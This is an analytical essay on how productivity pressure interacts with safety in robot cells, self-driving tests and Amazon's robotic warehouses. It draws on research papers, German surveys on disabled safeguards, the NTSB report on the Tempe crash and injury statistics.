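In both cells, people spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture. For one cell, the method gave a proposed safety distance of 1.435 m, down from 1.744 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells during the test.

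The proposed cut would not let the arm run faster. With the invented reaction time, braking rate and allowance used earlier, a 1.744 m field allows 1.76 m/s, while a 1.435 m field allows only 1.39 m/s. Any gain has to come from fewer stops, or from the arm having previously run below its permitted speed. The method uses the record of people's movements to count stops, not to shorten the required distance, because someone who enters a corner of the cell once a month needs the same stopping distance as someone who stands there all day.

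The trial is encouraging because it took place in real production, but it covered only two cells. Confidentiality agreements with the companies limited the results to aggregated figures, which the researchers call indicative. They don't report whether either company adopted the smaller field or what they compared the 9% with, so the gain can't be credited to the 31 cm with any confidence. The paper also has no figures on near misses or contacts.

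The team could not find any other companies willing to take part. Both participants were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. In the integrator survey, only 32% thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a cell already in operation. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that a gain of this size isn't enough to persuade companies, and that the method would work best before a cell goes into service. Having to reassess a cell slows down useful changes, but it also discourages managers from shrinking a field on a whim, so making reassessment as easy as possible would have risks of its own.

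### Recovering time without changing the limits

Other researchers leave the safety settings alone and try to trigger slowdowns less often. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), Faroni, Spanò and colleagues do this by reordering the robot's tasks. In their laboratory, an arm placed items into four boxes while an operator packed, inspected and refilled nearby. A neural network learned to predict how much the safety system would slow the arm for each box, using data from about 90 minutes of operation. The robot then chose the box with the smallest expected slowdown.

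The average task took 18.6 seconds, about 25% less than the 24.7 seconds it took when the robot chose at random. The saving fell to 19% when the robot could replace the boxes only after filling all four, because it had fewer choices. In simulation, the saving was about 12%. Simply choosing the box farthest from the operator saved almost no time, because the operator had often moved by the time the arm got there.

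These were small tests in a structured job, and the operator had to press a button at the start of each operation so that the system could track what they were doing. But errors in this method are fairly harmless. When the researchers trained the network on the wrong safety settings, tasks took 6% to 9% longer, and the safety system still slowed the arm whenever a person came close.

Tonola and colleagues change the arm's path instead. Their planner estimates how much the safety system would slow the arm on each possible route and picks the route expected to take the least time, updating its choice up to five times a second. In simulations where a person stayed near the arm for 20 seconds, this cut movement time by about 60% compared with methods that only slowed the arm or looked for the shortest clear path.

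The advantage was smaller on a real arm, which the team ran at 30% of its maximum speed for safety. At that speed, the person had often left before the arm reached the part of its path that the planner had changed. The planner therefore helps most when people stay close to a fast arm for a long time, and it does no better than slowing the arm down when people are near a slow arm only briefly.

A third approach resizes the zones around the arm as it moves. Bajrami and colleagues cite a 2022 controller by Scalera and colleagues that cut total task time by up to 26.5% compared with a similar dynamic method, and by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to what the controller adds, since much of the larger one comes from abandoning fixed zones. Bajrami and colleagues say such controllers have mostly been tested in simulation or in single-arm laboratories.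 Their own 9% gain, from working cells, is far lower, but they changed only the configuration, not the controller.

### Which speed gains keep the margin

Speed can increase without using up the safety margin if the separation or contact requirement still holds when checked with measured values or values prescribed by a standard. Better brakes meet this condition once an engineer has measured the stopping distance with the heaviest load. A faster sensor or a new walkway that keeps passers-by out of the field also meets it. A different task or path does too, provided that the safety system still enforces the limit.

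A performance gain uses up the safety margin if the arm moves faster but the protective field stays the same, or if someone gets the safety calculation to pass by assuming, without evidence, that people move more slowly or that the measurement error is smaller. Adding load to an arm that relies on gentle contact for safety also uses up the margin, even if the arm's speed doesn't change.

Controllers that predict human movement are harder to judge. The usual formula assumes that the person walks towards the arm at a constant speed. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict how close they will get to the arm while it brakes. In a simulation lasting a little over four hours, the paper's preferred controller completed 789 laps of a pick-and-place route,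 while a standard controller completed 41, or about one every six minutes.

Part of that difference arose because the new controller could swerve around the person, while the standard one had to stay on its path. The new controller also reached only 93% of the set points on its route, against 100% for the standard one. A version with no bound on its swerving completed the most laps, 994, and would rank first by laps alone. But it reached only 63% of the set points, and it strayed into the operator's workspace and intruded on the operator more than the other two did.

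In a laboratory run with a real arm and a person, the preferred controller sometimes let the predicted distance fall below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person. This happened when the person approached quickly, because the arm couldn't reverse at once. The researchers call this potentially hazardous and suggest a larger allowance $C$, which would slow the arm somewhat. Prediction may well turn out to be a safe way to save time, but 789 laps is too high an estimate of what it can deliver safely. A better estimate would require repeating the comparison with an allowance that prevents these episodes. A factory would also need a tracking sensor certified for safety, and Parma and colleagues report that these have only recently come onto the market.

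Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of a used-up margin in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*. Their robot arms move as if springs pulled them towards the goal and pushed them away from people's hands. To check the separation, they assumed a hand speed of 0.8 m/s, because the workspace was small, and calculated a required distance of about 0.35 m. At 1.6 m/s, with their other values unchanged, the required distance would have been 0.53 m.

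In trials that each lasted more than a minute, people were closer than even the shorter distance of 0.35 m for between 0.5 and 4.6 seconds on average, depending on the strength and range of the springs. The camera updated the hand's position every 0.1 s, and that interval alone is longer than the reaction time of 0.08 s used in the calculation. Stronger, longer-range springs did reduce the violations in the experiment. The controller also limits how hard the arm pushes, so a brief approach need not injure anyone, but showing that would require contact measurements.

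Zhang and colleagues also timed slow, medium and fast settings. The job took 144.5 seconds on the slow setting and 88.5 seconds on the fast one, which is 39% less time. The test used two robots with no people in the workspace, so it can't show how much of the separation distance the faster setting would have used up.

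## How pressure for output loosens or switches off protection

A protective field of the right size does nothing once somebody has switched off the scanner. People usually disable protection because it slows down work they have to finish, not because they are reckless. An economic theory and a theory from safety research both explain why they do it, and surveys of German factories provide a partial check on each.

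### One worker, two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Paying these workers for results affects what they work on as well as how hard they work.

Suppose a technician looks after a robot cell for an eight-hour shift. An hour of production yields 100 items, which earn the company 30 cents each. An hour of safety checks, such as cleaning the scanner and testing the protective stop, yields none. But the first hour of checks prevents $90 of expected accident losses, the second $60 and the third $40, and further checks add nothing. The technician, who doesn't want to get hurt, values those three hours of checks at $20, $10 and $4. Management counts items but cannot see the checks.

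| Bonus per item | Hours of checks | Items | Earnings | Expected accident losses | Earnings minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 500 | $150 | $0 | $150 |
| 5 cents | 2 | 600 | $180 | $40 | $140 |
| 15 cents | 1 | 700 | $210 | $100 | $110 |

A bonus of 5 cents pays $5 an hour, more than the third hour of checks is worth to the technician, who spends that hour on production instead. At 15 cents, the technician gives up the second hour of checks too. Output for the shift is then 40% higher, but the value left after accident losses is more than a quarter lower. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and management sees only the rise in output.

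In the full model, workers also choose how much effort to make in total. With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best bonus rate is, in simplified notation,

$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-k\,B_2}{1+R}$$

Here $B_1$ is the value of an extra hour of production, $B_2$ is the value of an extra hour of checks, and $k$ is the hours of checks lost for each extra hour of production. $R$ is never negative, and it grows with the amount of luck in the output figure and with the worker's dislike of an unpredictable income. If production is worth $30 an hour, checks are worth $60, and each extra hour of production displaces 0.8 hours of checks, the numerator is 30 − 0.8 × 60 = −18, so the employer should pay no output bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers would respond to a bonus.

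In the model, output and safety can be compatible. If a clean scanner causes fewer false stops, checks make production easier, so $k$ can be negative, in which case a bonus for output also encourages checks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers understand the trade-off and respond to rewards, which can include promotion or keeping their jobs. Their model therefore predicts that protection weakens soon after an incentive is introduced and recovers when the incentive is removed.

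### Drift towards the boundary

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a slower process that can happen without bonuses. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) pictures daily work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company fails financially; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can manage; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Managers push to cut costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, so both tend to move the work towards the safety boundary.

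A large risk can develop without anyone deciding to take it, because people try small variations and the ones that save time become normal practice. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of the paper, adds that people never follow rules to the letter. An investigator can therefore nearly always find a broken rule after an accident, even if staff had broken it every day for years without harm.

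Layers of protection make the drift harder to notice. Suppose people enter a robot's danger zone 1,000 times a year, and three independent safeguards each fail on one entry in 100. All three fail together about once in 1,000 years. Removing one safeguard shortens the expected interval to ten years, but the cell will probably still run for several years without an accident, and people are likely to conclude that the safeguard was unnecessary. Removing a second would lead to about ten accidents a year.

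Rasmussen assumes that pressure is constant and that people cannot easily see the boundary of safe conditions. He predicts that safety will erode gradually, even when workers earn a fixed wage, until an accident happens that looks sudden. His remedy is visible indicators of where safe conditions end, rather than a change in pay. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, he argued that companies need these indicators because they must constantly adapt to competition.

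His account is hard to refute. A factory without accidents may be far from the boundary or just short of it, and both possibilities fit his account unless somebody measures the distance independently.

### Disabled safeguards in German factories

The most detailed evidence comes from the HVBG, at the time the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports two surveys on disabled safeguards, mainly in metalworking. The general survey consisted of 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from inspectors and safety specialists and the rest from other people on training courses. For the detailed survey, inspectors recorded 202 machines on which they had found a disabled safeguard or staff had pointed one out.

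Respondents to the general survey estimated that almost 37% of protective devices were permanently or temporarily out of action. The companies' safety specialists put the share at just under a third. Nobody counted the devices, though later publications often present the 37% as a measured rate. A rate can't be calculated from the 202 machines either, because inspectors included only machines with a disabled safeguard.

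When the researchers asked an open question about reasons, 43% of the answers concerned time or output: faster work (22%), time or performance pressure (14%) and higher production (7%). Convenience was also a common answer. In the detailed survey, about a quarter of respondents named a faster process or higher productivity as the benefit, and a similar share wanted a better view of the work.

Several findings fit Rasmussen's drift better than a simple response to pay. Workers who had disabled a safeguard for a particular task left it disabled in automatic operation in 69% of cases. Inspectors rated the resulting danger at an average of 4.23 on a six-point scale, but operators rated it at 2.53, and more than 80% of operators did not feel unsafe. The machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, not all of which the researchers could attribute to the disabled safeguard, so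 the operators of around four in five machines had seen nothing go wrong. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that people learn from such uneventful experience that nothing ever happens.

Managers often knew that safeguards were being disabled. The company tolerated it in almost 60% of the detailed cases, and in about 14%, respondents said that operators were expected to do it.

Another explanation is that the safeguards are badly designed. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, attributes most cases to flaws in the machine's protective concept, which make people experience the safeguard as harassment. The HVBG data partly support this. Where workers had disabled protection for automatic running or setting up, 30% to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the job.

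Bad design and pressure for output probably work together. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, an awkward guard raises $k$, because each hour of safe working then means losing more production. Pressure makes people less willing to accept that loss. The two problems still need different remedies, since a stricter rule does little for a technician who can't see the part that needs adjusting. Disabling the guard also hides the design fault, because the operator clears each stoppage quickly, the purchasing department hears no complaint, and the manufacturer never learns that the machine needs a better safe mode.

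A later survey, held between 2020 and 2022, collected 839 responses, mostly from safety specialists. According to *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, published by the HVBG's successor, the DGUV, respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had a disabled safeguard, 10% permanently and 17.2% for certain tasks. This doesn't establish a decline from the earlier 37%, because the earlier question concerned devices instead of machines and covered fewer industries. However, 57.3% of respondents thought the practice had become less common over ten years.

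Just over half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a disabled safeguard. Where superiors had tolerated the practice, the estimated share of machines with disabled safeguards was 33%, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Disabled safeguards had caused accidents at 36.8% of the companies where superiors tolerated them and at 17.9% of the others. The DGUV takes this as evidence of managers' influence, which is plausible, but the same person answered all the questions. Some respondents also looked after several companies, and someone who sees more machines is more likely to have come across both a tolerant manager and an accident.

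These surveys covered machines in general, so they don't give a rate for robots, but one result is encouraging for robot cells that rely on sensors. In the later survey, only 14.9% of respondents thought people often or constantly disabled devices such as light barriers, compared with 45.4% for movable guards such as interlocked doors. The DGUV says this is because staff usually find devices such as light barriers less disruptive. A scanner that halts an arm whenever somebody walks down the aisle might well lose that advantage.

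### The Tempe crash

A self-driving car is also a robot, and one fatal crash left an unusually complete record of how the car's developers had limited its protection. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline from the car's data.

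The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

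The system then began a one-second "action suppression" that Uber had programmed. During this second, it held back emergency braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator at the start. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because of concerns about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the second had passed, the system calculated that it could not avoid a crash within its braking limits. Its design did not allow full braking just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

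Besides the one-second delay, a limit on how quickly braking could increase also mattered. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², but could increase its deceleration by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking from a steady speed. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that immediate full braking at the 1.2-second mark would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph. If braking had started then but increased only at the permitted rate, the impact speed would still have been 30 to 35 mph.

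The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for deciding which system's command took priority. The journalistic account *Blind Spot* reports only that Uber had disabled emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically.

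Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. In the simulations, its emergency braking avoided the crash in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo system available during automated driving, so the conflict could have been solved earlier.

With both forms of braking restricted, the main safeguard was the person in the driver's seat. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that its testing unit had no formal safety plan. Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, which would have given an operator little reason to expect an emergency.

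The sequence resembles Rasmussen's drift because several layers of protection had weakened before anyone died. But there is less evidence of commercial pressure than of weak protection. The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture, but not an output or comfort target. False alarms were also a safety concern, because needless hard braking could have caused more rear-end collisions. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. However, Uber's solution relied on an attentive operator and did too little to keep the operator attentive.

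### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at the humanoid-robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, and the case is pending. He alleges that Figure dismissed several of his safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports his claim that he warned the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". He also claims that Figure fired him in September, days after his most direct written complaints.

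Figure denies the claims, attributes the dismissal to poor performance and says it will contest the suit, according to the news aggregator AllMind. Gruendel says he received a favourable review in July and that the company cited a "change in business direction" when it dismissed him. The blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* also cites his June LinkedIn post, which praised Figure's "safety-forward approach". That praise fits poorly with his complaint, though employees often write more kindly about their employer in public than in internal messages.

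No ruling or settlement has become public since the filing. Until a court examines the evidence, the case can't show that commercial pressure loosened any safeguard at Figure.

### Does safety pay for itself?

Many managers would object that accidents reduce output. A collision stops the line, breaks equipment and brings in investigators, so a company that wants high output should want safe robots. On this view, the technician's employer in the first example made a mistake that would soon put it at a disadvantage to its competitors.

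Apfeld and colleagues note that safety technology need not reduce productivity, and that in many machines it protects the workpiece and the machine as well as the operator. If staff disable a guard that protects the workpiece, some of the harm soon shows up in the production figures as spoiled parts.

How far the argument applies depends on how often the harm occurs and who pays for it. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 a shift in lost output and prevents one of the harms below. All the figures are invented.

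| Harm prevented | Frequency without the safeguard | Total cost of one event | Company's share | Company's expected cost per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smashed goods and a stopped line | 1 in 20 shifts | $2,000 | All | $100 |
| Severe injury | 1 in 20,000 shifts | $2 million | All | $100 |
| Severe injury, mostly at others' expense | 1 in 20,000 shifts | $2 million | A quarter | $25 |

When the harm is smashed goods, the safeguard saves the company a net $50 a shift, and a manager who removes it will notice the losses within weeks. A severe injury has the same expected cost if the company pays for all of it, so the safeguard is still a good investment. But without the safeguard, a cell that runs 500 shifts a year would have such an accident only about once in 40 years. A manager who removes it and stays for five years has an 88% chance of never seeing one, and will report higher output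 during that time.

If the injured person, their family and the public bear three-quarters of the cost, even a perfectly informed manager gains by removing the safeguard, as long as only profit counts. Experience can't correct this, because the manager is right about the company's interests. Insurance premiums, fines and damages can correct it if they shift enough of the cost back onto the company.

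The German surveys don't show how much output companies gain by disabling safeguards, because the researchers asked about reasons and accidents but did not measure production. Apfeld and colleagues write of a "supposed or real" increase in output and suspect that it is sometimes an excuse. Many of these workers may accept extra danger for very little extra production. Although harm is rare at any one machine, it seems to be common across an industry, since about half of the respondents to the later survey knew of an accident or near miss that a disabled safeguard had caused.

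Slow injuries also weaken the objection, because a company's output figures can stay high while the injuries develop. A worker whose shoulder wears out over three years keeps producing for most of that time, and may leave before the injury costs the company anything.

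## Warehouses where robots set the pace of human work

The argument about Amazon's warehouses mainly concerns injuries that develop slowly. Strains and sprains from repetitive motion, awkward postures or heavy lifting account for more than half of Amazon's recordable injuries, according to figures the company published in March 2026. Academics, journalists, Senate staff and Amazon's own analysts have tried to establish whether the robots' pace causes injuries. They disagree partly because they counted different injuries.

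### What the robots change

In a traditional warehouse, a picker walks to a shelf, finds the item, reaches or bends for it, scans it and walks on. Pickers can walk miles a day, and they may have to climb a ladder to get a heavy item from a high shelf. But their arms and shoulders rest while they walk.

Amazon's robots bring racks to the workers who take goods out of them, which removes most of the walking. The racks often arrive one right after another. Other workers, called stowers, load goods into the racks.

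When the expected pace rose from about 100 items an hour to as many as 400, a picker's time per item fell from 36 seconds to nine. If reaching for an item and placing it takes six seconds, the picker's arms work for 10 minutes of each hour at the old pace and 40 at the new one. The pauses between items also shrink from 30 seconds to three, which may be too short for a tired muscle to recover.

Reveal's *Amazon's robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), an investigation led by Will Evans, quotes Cecilia Hoyos, who had worked at Amazon for nine years, recalling that she and her colleagues first thought the robots were "so cool". She soon found that standing for ten hours and repeating the same motions was harder on her body than walking. In December 2015, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sent Amazon a warning letter about a robotic warehouse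 in New Jersey, citing repeated bending and exertion, and ten-hour shifts spent standing. The agency suggested adding a rest break and moving workers between jobs during the day.

### Fewer severe injuries, more strains

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023; published in the ILR Review in 2025) compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and traditional warehouses. The sample covered more than 140 US warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries, which make people miss work, were 40% lower at robotic sites, while non-severe injuries, which often lead to lighter duties instead, were 77% higher.

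Reveal obtained Amazon's weekly injury records for more than 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019. Among sites that ship small and medium-sized items, the rate of serious injuries was more than 50% higher at those with robots. This seems to contradict what Burtch and colleagues found, but Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to days off or job restrictions, so its figure includes many injuries that they would call non-severe.

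The two results can fit together. If a traditional site has $S$ severe and $N$ non-severe injuries per 100 workers, the study's percentages imply that a robotic site has

$$0.60\,S+1.77\,N$$

The robotic site's total is higher than the traditional site's whenever $N$ is more than about half of $S$. Suppose a traditional site has 1 severe injury and 3.3 non-severe ones per 100 workers, or 4.3 in all. The robotic site would then have 0.6 severe and 5.8 non-severe injuries, or 6.4 in all, 50% more. The ratio of 3.3 is chosen to match Reveal's result, and the two groups of injuries may not match exactly, but both findings could be true of the same warehouses.

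Both comparisons are observational. Amazon decides which sites get robots, and those sites may be newer, busier or more likely to hire inexperienced people. Whether an injury counts as severe also depends partly on the employer. If a robotic site has more light work to offer, a worker with a sprained ankle may stay on light duty there but take time off at a traditional site. The same injury would then count as severe only at the traditional site. Classifying injuries by type, such as a fracture or a strained shoulder, would avoid that problem.

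Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) reports that Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury and said that the recovery time it grants inflated the numbers. That is a fair objection to comparing Amazon with employers that grant less, but it doesn't explain a gap between Amazon's robotic and non-robotic warehouses unless the company grants more recovery time at the robotic ones.

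### Is it the pace?

Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to faster work. One reason is that the rise was especially sharp around the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale, according to George Mason University. If robots caused strains only through something like badly designed stations, the gap in injuries between robotic and traditional sites should stay about the same all year.

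Peak season changes more than the pace of work, though. Reveal quotes an internal Amazon report from June 2019 that linked rising injuries before Prime Day to mandatory overtime and to the 1,200 to 2,000 seasonal workers joining each robotic site in one region. Traditional sites have busy seasons too, so comparing the two groups in the same weeks accounts for some of the effect of overtime and new workers, but for less of it if robotic sites take on more newcomers.

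Amazon also suspended some protective measures when demand rose. It had been testing job rotation, much as OSHA had recommended, and injuries had fallen. Half of the sites in the test stopped rotating workers during Prime week in 2019. Another trial blocked off the highest and lowest shelves so that workers wouldn't have to stretch or stoop, and five of the six warehouses involved paused it before Prime Day. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts roughly this response when output becomes more valuable. Lost protection, as well as speed, may therefore explain some of the extra injuries at peak.

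### The 2020 pause in discipline

In March 2020, during the pandemic, Amazon stopped monitoring work rates, paused automatic warnings to its slowest workers and offered unlimited unpaid time off until May. Total injury rates at its warehouses fell to 40% below their 2019 level.

According to Senate HELP Committee staff, Amazon's Project Soteria analysed 28 weeks of work by about 423,000 employees and tested 42 possible influences on injuries. Injuries correlated most strongly with the number of orders at a site, the number of items each worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. For the average full-time worker, every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

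The team recommended keeping the pause on discipline and giving workers more time off. Amazon's leaders refused and asked for ideas that would cut injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". In October 2020, the company began warning only the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%, but it later went back to 5%.

Soteria's results are weaker evidence about speed than they first appear. The team suspected that warnings caused injuries through stress and fear of dismissal, but an injury could also lead to a warning. A picker with a sore shoulder may slow down, receive a warning and report the injury a week later. Time off is also hard to interpret, because someone who can go home with an aching back may never report it. The spring of 2020 was unusual in many other ways. Austin Nichols, an Amazon economist, later testified that the team had not controlled for confounding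 factors, and rejected its conclusion that pausing discipline had reduced injuries.

In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon calls Soteria "analytically unsound" and says it never used the project's paper. The Senate staff answer that Amazon's leaders rejected the recommendations in 2020 over concerns about lost output, and that the criticism of the methods came roughly two years later. That timing weakens Amazon's explanation of its decision but has no bearing on whether the analysis was sound.

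The same caution applies to Soteria's estimate that pickers could reach 341 items an hour without an increase in injuries. The estimate assumed seven other changes, including full staffing, a rise of more than 600% in unpaid time off, and many more warnings, which the same report had linked to higher injury risk. The Senate staff found no sign that Amazon tried these changes together.

### Are faster workers hurt less often?

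In 2022 another internal team found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at Amazon's robotic sites, but weak or no correlation at several other kinds of warehouse. An Amazon witness criticised the analysis for ignoring factors such as how long people had worked there. Soteria's team proposed leaving a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new rack arrived. Amazon then asked a group of economists and scientists called Core AI to check Soteria's work.

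Core AI reached the opposite conclusion. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The group suggested that slower workers had more "frailty", meaning a higher intrinsic likelihood of injury.

A comparison between fast and slow workers can't show what happens when a company speeds everyone up. Suppose experienced pickers handle 250 items an hour and have 2 injuries per 100 workers a year, while newcomers handle 100 items and have 4 injuries. The company then raises everyone's pace by a fifth, which raises everyone's risk by a tenth. Experienced pickers now handle 300 items an hour and have 2.2 injuries per 100 workers a year, while newcomers handle 120 items and have 4.4 injuries. The faster group still has half the injury rate of the slower one, even though the job has become more dangerous for both.

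Core AI acknowledged that it couldn't follow individuals over time, so some of the slow workers in its data may have been slow because they were already hurt. This is the same problem as with Soteria's warnings. Core AI also had data only on how fast people worked, not on how fast Amazon expected them to work, and it noted that a high target might make people rush.

A trial that added gaps between racks at some stations and compared them with others would have tested the question much more directly, but Core AI recommended against it and Amazon dropped it. Amazon instead tested holding a short safety meeting for new workers every two weeks rather than monthly, and concluded that this reduced their muscle and joint injuries.

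A job-rotation trial at a warehouse in Washington State between April and June 2021 offers some evidence that output and safety can both improve. Muscle and joint injuries fell by half when pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on another job. Their pick rate first dropped from 300 to 260 an hour but ended higher than it started. These are initial results from one site over about three months. Rotation reduces repetition without necessarily slowing the picking, so the results also suggest that total repetitions may matter as much as speed.

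### How much would a slower pace help?

Project Elderwand's limit was 1,940 picks per ten-hour shift. Workers averaged 2,398, and at some sites they picked more than 3,000. The team estimated that keeping to the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint injury by 19.1%.

That figure matches the reduction in picks, since 458 is 19.1% of 2,398. The team therefore seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to the number of picks. The team also reports that each extra 100 items in a shift raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, removing 458 picks would cut the risk by only 3% to 4%. The two estimates may refer to different injuries, but the gap is wide enough to change the decision. Losing nearly a fifth of each picker's output might well be justified if it prevented nearly a fifth of strains, but would be much harder to justify if it prevented only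 4%.

Soteria's proposed gaps could have brought the average close to Elderwand's limit of 216 items an hour. At 266 items an hour, a picker spends about 13.5 seconds on each. If each rack supplies three items, a ten-second gap before the next rack reduces the rate to about 213 an hour. The figure of three items per rack is invented, and with only one item per rack the same gap would reduce the rate to about 153.

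### Amazon's reply on speed

Amazon argues mainly that its deliveries have become faster while its injuries have fallen, so speed can't be what makes its warehouses dangerous. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers and having fewer steps between supplier and customer, not to pushing workers harder.

Faster delivery doesn't necessarily require faster work. A parcel can arrive a day earlier because it travelled 50 miles instead of 500, without the picker working any faster. But delivery times don't measure how many items each person handles an hour, so they can't show whether that rate affects injuries.

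Amazon also says its expectations are reasonable because it bases them on what the team at a site is achieving, so that most people meet them. This prevents targets that nobody can reach, but a target can still be unsafe, since a whole team can work at a pace that damages their backs. The standard can also rise if everyone speeds up to avoid ranking at the bottom.

Amazon also says its software now directs more picking and stowing to comfortable heights, which has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by 5% on average and on the shoulder by 7%. The company reports adding adjustable workstations and redesigned packing stations at some sites. These changes ease the strain of each movement, so they could reduce injuries even if the pace stayed the same.

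### Which injuries count

US employers report injuries to OSHA as a rate per 100 full-time workers:

$$\text{recordable injury rate}=\frac{\text{recordable injuries}\times 200{,}000}{\text{hours worked}}$$

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. Because the formula divides by hours worked, overtime raises the rate only if the extra hours are more dangerous than the rest. The lost-time rate uses the same formula but counts only injuries that make someone miss work.

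The choice between these rates can reverse a verdict. In this invented example, all figures are per 100 workers a year.

| | Warehouse A | Warehouse B |
|---|---|---|
| Worker misses work | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Worker moves to light duty | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Other treatment beyond first aid | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First aid only | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| **Lost-time rate** | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| **Recordable rate** | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| **All injuries** | 14.5 | 12.5 |

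B is safer by its lost-time rate and by a count of every cut and bruise, but more dangerous by its recordable rate. None of these measures shows how much people suffered. A strained shoulder that keeps someone on light duty for a year counts once, as does an injury that keeps someone off work for a single day.

Between 2019 and 2023, Amazon's US lost-time injury rate fell by 75%, while its recordable injury rate fell by 28%. If lost-time injuries made up about 37% of recordable injuries in 2019, their decline could account for the whole 28% fall. If their share was larger, other recordable injuries must have become more common.

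Amazon's worldwide recordable rate has continued to fall. Amazon reported that the rate was 34% lower in 2024 than in 2019, and by 2025 it was 43% lower. In its US warehouses, the 2025 recordable rate was 39% lower than in 2019 and the lost-time rate was 79% lower, though the lost-time rate did not change between 2024 and 2025.

### The starting year

The size of the improvement depends on the starting year. The table uses the Senate staff's rates for Amazon's US warehouses. The first two rates are calculated from percentages the staff give.

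| Starting year | Recordable rate | Change by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 7.3 | −10% |
| 2018 | about 7.8 | −16% |
| 2019 | 9.0 | −27% |
| 2020 | 6.6 | −1% |

Amazon measures its progress from 2019, the year with the highest injury rate in the table. *Failure To Deliver* (2025), by the union-backed Strategic Organizing Center, starts from 2020, when the pandemic had pushed injuries unusually low, and argues that Amazon made no meaningful progress up to 2024. Each starting year favours the side that chose it. The report does show a fall from 6.5 to 6.0 between 2023 and 2024. If the rate in Amazon's US warehouses was 39% lower in 2025 than in 2019, it was about 5.5, well below every year in the table, and Amazon could by then claim real progress from any of these starting points.

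Amazon also told senators that its injury rates before 2020 were high because it had begun in 2016 to record every injury, however minor, while other companies under-report. Better recording could make a careful employer look dangerous, but a change in 2016 can't easily explain why the rate rose again between 2018 and 2019.

### Compared with whom?

Amazon's US warehouses had 6.5 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2023, compared with 4.8 for the warehousing industry overall. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, where the average was 5.4. It says this is fair because the buildings it includes in the comparison have an average of 1,400 employees.

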